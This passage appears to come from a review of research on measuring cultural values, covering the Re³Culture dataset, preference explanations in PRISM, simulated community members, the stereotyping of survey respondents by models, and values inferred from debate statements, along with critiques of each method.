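The topic scorer would agree with readers better than they agree with one another, better than the perfect value scorer does, and slightly better than the real personalised scorer did. The percentages are invented, but they show that agreement with readers can't rule out a confound. Training a model on readers' ratings may even strengthen a confound, since the model predicts the ratings better when it uses every cue that readers share. Adding more readers wouldn't help, because averaging removes only their personal differences. In this example, the average of a very large group would still be 60 per cent topic.

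To separate value from topic and tone, researchers have to vary the texts as well as the readers. The stress test for scorers, which varies stance and style separately, would work on people if it also varied topic. Different people should read each version so that nobody guesses the purpose. The ratings would show how much readers respond to topic and tone. Researchers could then test whether a scorer finds the same difference as readers do between two texts on one topic, since recognising the topic can't help it there.

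## Asking members of a culture for their value priorities: Re³Culture

Researchers can ask writers about their values as well as infer them from text. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked members of four Asian communities. The resulting dataset, Re³Culture, contains 6,402 records in which someone ranks the values that matter in a concrete situation and then writes an answer. Researchers can therefore compare the values a scorer infers from an answer with the writer's own ranking.

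### Recruiting the participants

Yao and colleagues describe more than 700 participants and 1,400 questionnaires from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but their detailed counts show 924 people who each completed two questionnaires. One covered Schwartz's ten values and the other Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and power distance (acceptance of unequal power). Judging by the published averages, only about 504 of the 924 people went on to the concrete situations.

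The team decided whether someone belonged to a community by considering nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and self-described identity together; none was enough on its own. It then chose people to cover a range of ages and genders, as well as regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore. Local annotation companies recruited the participants because the usual online platform had only a few dozen people in some of these countries. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models.

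### Screening the questions

The candidate questions came from real conversations with language models, online descriptions of customs and earlier value datasets. GPT-5.2 ran most of the screening, which had four steps:

- Values, and not just facts or phrasing, must decide the answer. The instructions warn against keeping a question merely because it contains words like "respect" or "loyalty". In a test on 100 questions, people agreed with 43 of the 50 that the model kept.
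- A web search must suggest that people actually face or discuss the situation.
- When several models answer in the role of different cultures, more than one order of values must be defensible, and the target culture's answers must differ from the others in substance.
- Changing the order of the values must plausibly change the decision itself.

The last step is meant to exclude questions whose answers differ across cultures only in topic or surface features. For example, "What should a family eat at New Year?" would get different answers in Seoul and Singapore, but the difference would have little to do with priorities. "Should a daughter who works abroad fly home every New Year?" requires people to weigh family duty against independence.

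Participants made the final selection of questions. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for importance in their culture, cultural distinctiveness and plausibility, and answered only those they rated at least 4 on all three.

For each question, participants saw a list of up to 12 values in everyday language, such as "maintaining social harmony and stability", and could add their own. They ranked the relevant values and wrote an answer guided by the ranking. They did this twice, once for what they thought their community expects and once for themselves.

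One Singaporean participant considered whether a person should stay in the background and not seek the spotlight. The participant ranked modesty first for the community, followed by rewarding competence. Their personal ranking put rewarding competence first and left out modesty. Yet both answers reject the idea that people should have to stay in the background. A scorer relying on that conclusion would probably find achievement or self-direction in both answers and miss that modesty came first in one of them.

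### General profiles and concrete situations

A person's general value profile poorly predicted their priorities in a situation. Yao and colleagues had a model translate the ranked values into Schwartz's ten. For each pair of values that a participant had ranked differently for a situation, they checked whether the participant's questionnaire put the two in the same order. It did about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Other people's questionnaires matched the participant's rankings less often the more their profiles differed from the participant's, so the profiles do contain some information.

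Measurement error could explain part of this result. The questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values, and the model's translation adds more error. But priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity had a larger share of the stated priorities than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but a much smaller share on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

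Stated priorities were more alike when two answers came from the same culture and concerned the same topic than when either the culture or the topic differed. This supports comparing groups only on the same topics, as matching does.

Part of the topic effect comes from the method, however, because each question had its own list of values. A question about law is more likely than one about careers to include "following laws and established rules" as a choice.

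### Why people prefer one response to another

Developers often align models by training them on people's choices between two responses. Yao and colleagues used PRISM, an earlier dataset, to find out whether such choices reveal values. In PRISM, 1,500 people from many countries talked to language models, rated the responses and explained their ratings. The researchers used only conversations about values or controversial subjects, and had a model classify the reasons people gave.

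Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the response's values, compared with 55.7 per cent for helpfulness, 29.5 per cent for factual accuracy and 17.4 per cent for fluency. Mentions of values didn't rise steadily as the two responses' values grew further apart. The share of explanations that mentioned them was 5.7 per cent in the quarter of pairs with the most similar values, then 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 per cent in the quarters with progressively less similar values.

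People may leave out their real reasons, or call a response helpful because they agree with it, so 11.4 per cent could be too low. Even a higher figure would not make the choices easier to interpret, because people can prefer a response for its values, accuracy or style, and a model trained to predict preferences will learn all of these together.

### The same answer for different reasons

Yao and colleagues also looked for pairs of people who gave similar answers but ranked different values. In one pair, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The table shows the information a scorer would have. Its Schwartz labels are illustrative.

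| | Participant from Singapore | Participant from China |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Hold media companies responsible | Hold media companies responsible |
| Main reason | Information should be accurate and verifiable | Misinformation harms society and threatens public order |
| Label from the conclusion alone | Security | Security |
| Label from the reason | No obvious match | Security |

A scorer that uses only the conclusions must give both people the same score. Adding a stance classifier wouldn't help, because both people support the same thing. A scorer that uses their reasons could separate them, but one that relies on topic might still label both as security, since people often discuss misinformation as a threat. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

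Reading the whole answer doesn't always reveal the author's priorities either. A model judge rated 34.9 per cent of participants' answers as clearly following their rankings, 60.4 per cent as fitting the chosen values without showing their order, and 4.7 per cent as conflicting with the ranking. When Yao and colleagues swapped the top two values in each ranking and left the answers unchanged, the judge rated only 15.5 per cent of the answers as conflicting with the altered ranking.

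Re³Culture emphasises that the swap made the match worse, which shows that the order carries some information. For scoring, it matters more that the judge rarely objected. A better judge might notice more, but the writers had just ranked their values and were trying to write accordingly, so an ordinary forum post probably reveals even less about which value its author puts first.

### Models in the role of community members

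Developers sometimes have models play members of a culture because recruiting people is expensive. Yao and colleagues tested this with models including GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, regional models from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B they had trained on data about particular countries. Role-play made the models' values more like the community's, but random subsets of the real participants matched the full sample much better than the models did.

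The simulated people also varied less than real ones. In nearly every community, their value priorities were closer to those participants thought their community expected than to the participants' own. They resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than those from smaller groups, such as Eurasians.

Like the stories that change little besides the names, simulated populations can look culturally varied without containing much variety. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models' survey answers are much more concentrated than people's, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models share a narrower set of values than any human population. Both papers depend on questionnaire-style answers, which are often unstable. By the test in *Measurement Validity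 in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the median model's answers to four of ten survey items were too unstable to interpret.

### Alignment by stereotyping

A model can match a group better on average by treating its members as more alike than they are. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this with seven models and 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. The models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions, first with no information about the person and then with a profile that included age, education, occupation and continent.

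Profiles raised the average correlation between predicted and real answers for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. To see whether the predictions fitted individuals or groups, Zhong and colleagues calculated a homogenisation rate, the share of people whose predicted answers are closer to their group's typical answers than their real answers are. For example, if a group's typical answer to a question is 5 and a member answered 9, a prediction of 6 is closer to the typical answer than the member's real answer is. The study makes this comparison over all 55 answers together.

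Replacing a person's answers with those of a random member of the same group gives a rate of about 50 per cent. The rate was between 55.3 and 83.2 per cent for the five models that profiles helped. Profiles made Qwen2.5-7B's predictions less accurate, but its rate was still 69.4 per cent.

A high homogenisation rate isn't necessarily a mistake. If a model knows only that a man is 57, works in an office and lives in Europe, the typical answer for such men may be its best guess. A model that always gave that answer would have a rate of nearly 100 per cent, and might still be as accurate as the profile allows. The stronger evidence of stereotyping is that five of the seven models made groups more different from one another than they really are, which good guesses wouldn't do. GPT-5.1 was not one of the five, even though its rate was 80.8 per cent. Whatever the cause of a high rate, a population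 built from such predictions would have too little variety.

Zhong and colleagues then replaced the profiles with conversations about careers or investments. The average rate across the seven models fell from 66.2 to 43.8 per cent, and GPT-5.1's fell to 32.4. They interpret this as a partial recovery of individuality, which is doubtful because GPT-5 wrote the user's side of the conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained no further evidence of what the real person valued. Although GPT-5.1's predictions were less like the group's answers, they also became less accurate, with the correlation falling from 0.613 to 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones.

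In 80 real conversations from PRISM, the predictions of three of four models also moved further from the group averages than they had with profiles. This comparison measured only the distance from the average, not whether the predictions were right.

### Judging alignment one interaction at a time

If priorities depend on the situation, a single alignment score for a model may make little sense. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue that cultural alignment is "only meaningful at the level of individual interactions". They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink communicates something, and recognising a wink requires knowing the context.

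Orlowski and colleagues argue that alignment requires a model to represent the relevant cultural context, be able to express layers of meaning such as respect and hierarchy, and respond to the cultural cues in the user's prompt. Users then decide whether the response is culturally meaningful. The researchers therefore recommend feedback from diverse users and ethnographic study of real conversations over general benchmarks. Their argument fits the example of "uncle", whose value content also depends on who is speaking.

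Some experimental evidence supports testing behaviour in context. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, had five people in each of 12 countries judge whether AI responses showed behaviours such as stereotyping or political bias. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 underlying questions. With five people per country, some of the disagreement could be chance. A model had also adapted the examples to each country, so people in different countries judged different texts.

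The objection to the interaction-only view is practical, because a clinic choosing a chatbot for its patients has to predict how future conversations will go. It could sample the kinds of conversation it expects, have patients judge them, and average the results. The average would describe the model in that clinic, not its alignment with a whole culture, but it would be enough to choose between two chatbots.

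*CURE* tries to keep the context within a benchmark by asking models to justify their decisions in four kinds of scenario. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls for communities to help design the evaluations themselves. Re³Culture does this only in part, since its participants chose from questions that a model had already screened.

### Inferring values from debate statements

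Another approach is to ask models about ordinary controversies without mentioning any culture. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) argue that a prompt naming a nationality tests a model's knowledge of that culture, not the values the model itself expresses. They collected 281 statements from the debating site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked four models whether they agreed.

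Agreeing with each statement counts for or against one or more of Hofstede's dimensions, on a scale from −2 to +2. For example, agreeing to ban unpaid internships counts as low power distance. The four models assigned these scores. Four people checked a sample and confirmed 94.65 per cent of the judgements that a statement was relevant to a dimension. Their median scores differed from the models' by 0.33 to 0.59 points on average, though individual people differed by up to 1.20.

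Negru and colleagues report that on all six dimensions, the American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) differed from the Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5) in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people. But this comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which exaggerates the differences. Across all the relevant statements, DeepSeek looked more American than Chinese on power distance, and it was the most indulgent of the four models, although Chinese culture scores as restrained in surveys. Two models per country are also too few to attribute a difference to the country.

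Not naming a culture removes one cue, and everyday statements are harder to recognise as a values test than questionnaire items. But the method infers values from conclusions alone, so it can't distinguish between people or models that agree with a statement for different reasons. For example, one statement is that Britain should stay in the European Union if the only alternative is a hard Brexit. Negru and colleagues interpret the American models' agreement as a preference for stability and predictability, but a model could also agree because it favours free trade or international cooperation.

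### Are stated priorities the real ones?

Participants in Re³Culture stated their reasons, but people can decide on an answer first and then choose values that justify it. Ranking the values before writing doesn't prevent this, because participants had already read the question. The close match between rankings and answers is only weak evidence that the values led to the answers, because reviewers sent back records in which a lower-ranked value drove the answer.

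The reviewers may also have widened the gap between personal and community values. Participants failed the check if their two answers were very similar in more than 80 per cent of records, which would have given people who share their community's values a reason to look for differences.

Models influenced which cultural differences could appear in the dataset. The screening favoured questions that models answered differently when playing different cultures. It could easily remove real differences that were missing from the models' answers, and it could keep differences based on stereotypes. Participants then had to rate each question as culturally distinctive, so the dataset probably overstates how much the four cultures differ in everyday life. The lists of values also came from models' answers, although participants could add to them.

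Yao and colleagues don't claim that their samples represent national populations. They required participants to have some familiarity with language models, which probably excluded some older and less educated people. Averages for small subgroups are noisy. The 6,402 records cover 4,219 questions, with at most three people per question in each country, which is too few to show how a community's views on any one question are distributed.

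A follow-up question could test whether stated priorities guide people's judgements. Researchers could ask the two participants who agreed about misinformation whether a newspaper should delay an accurate report that might cause panic. If their rankings were sincere, the one who put accuracy first should be more likely to oppose the delay. With enough such pairs, researchers could also test scorers by checking whether the values a scorer finds in the first answer predict the second answer.
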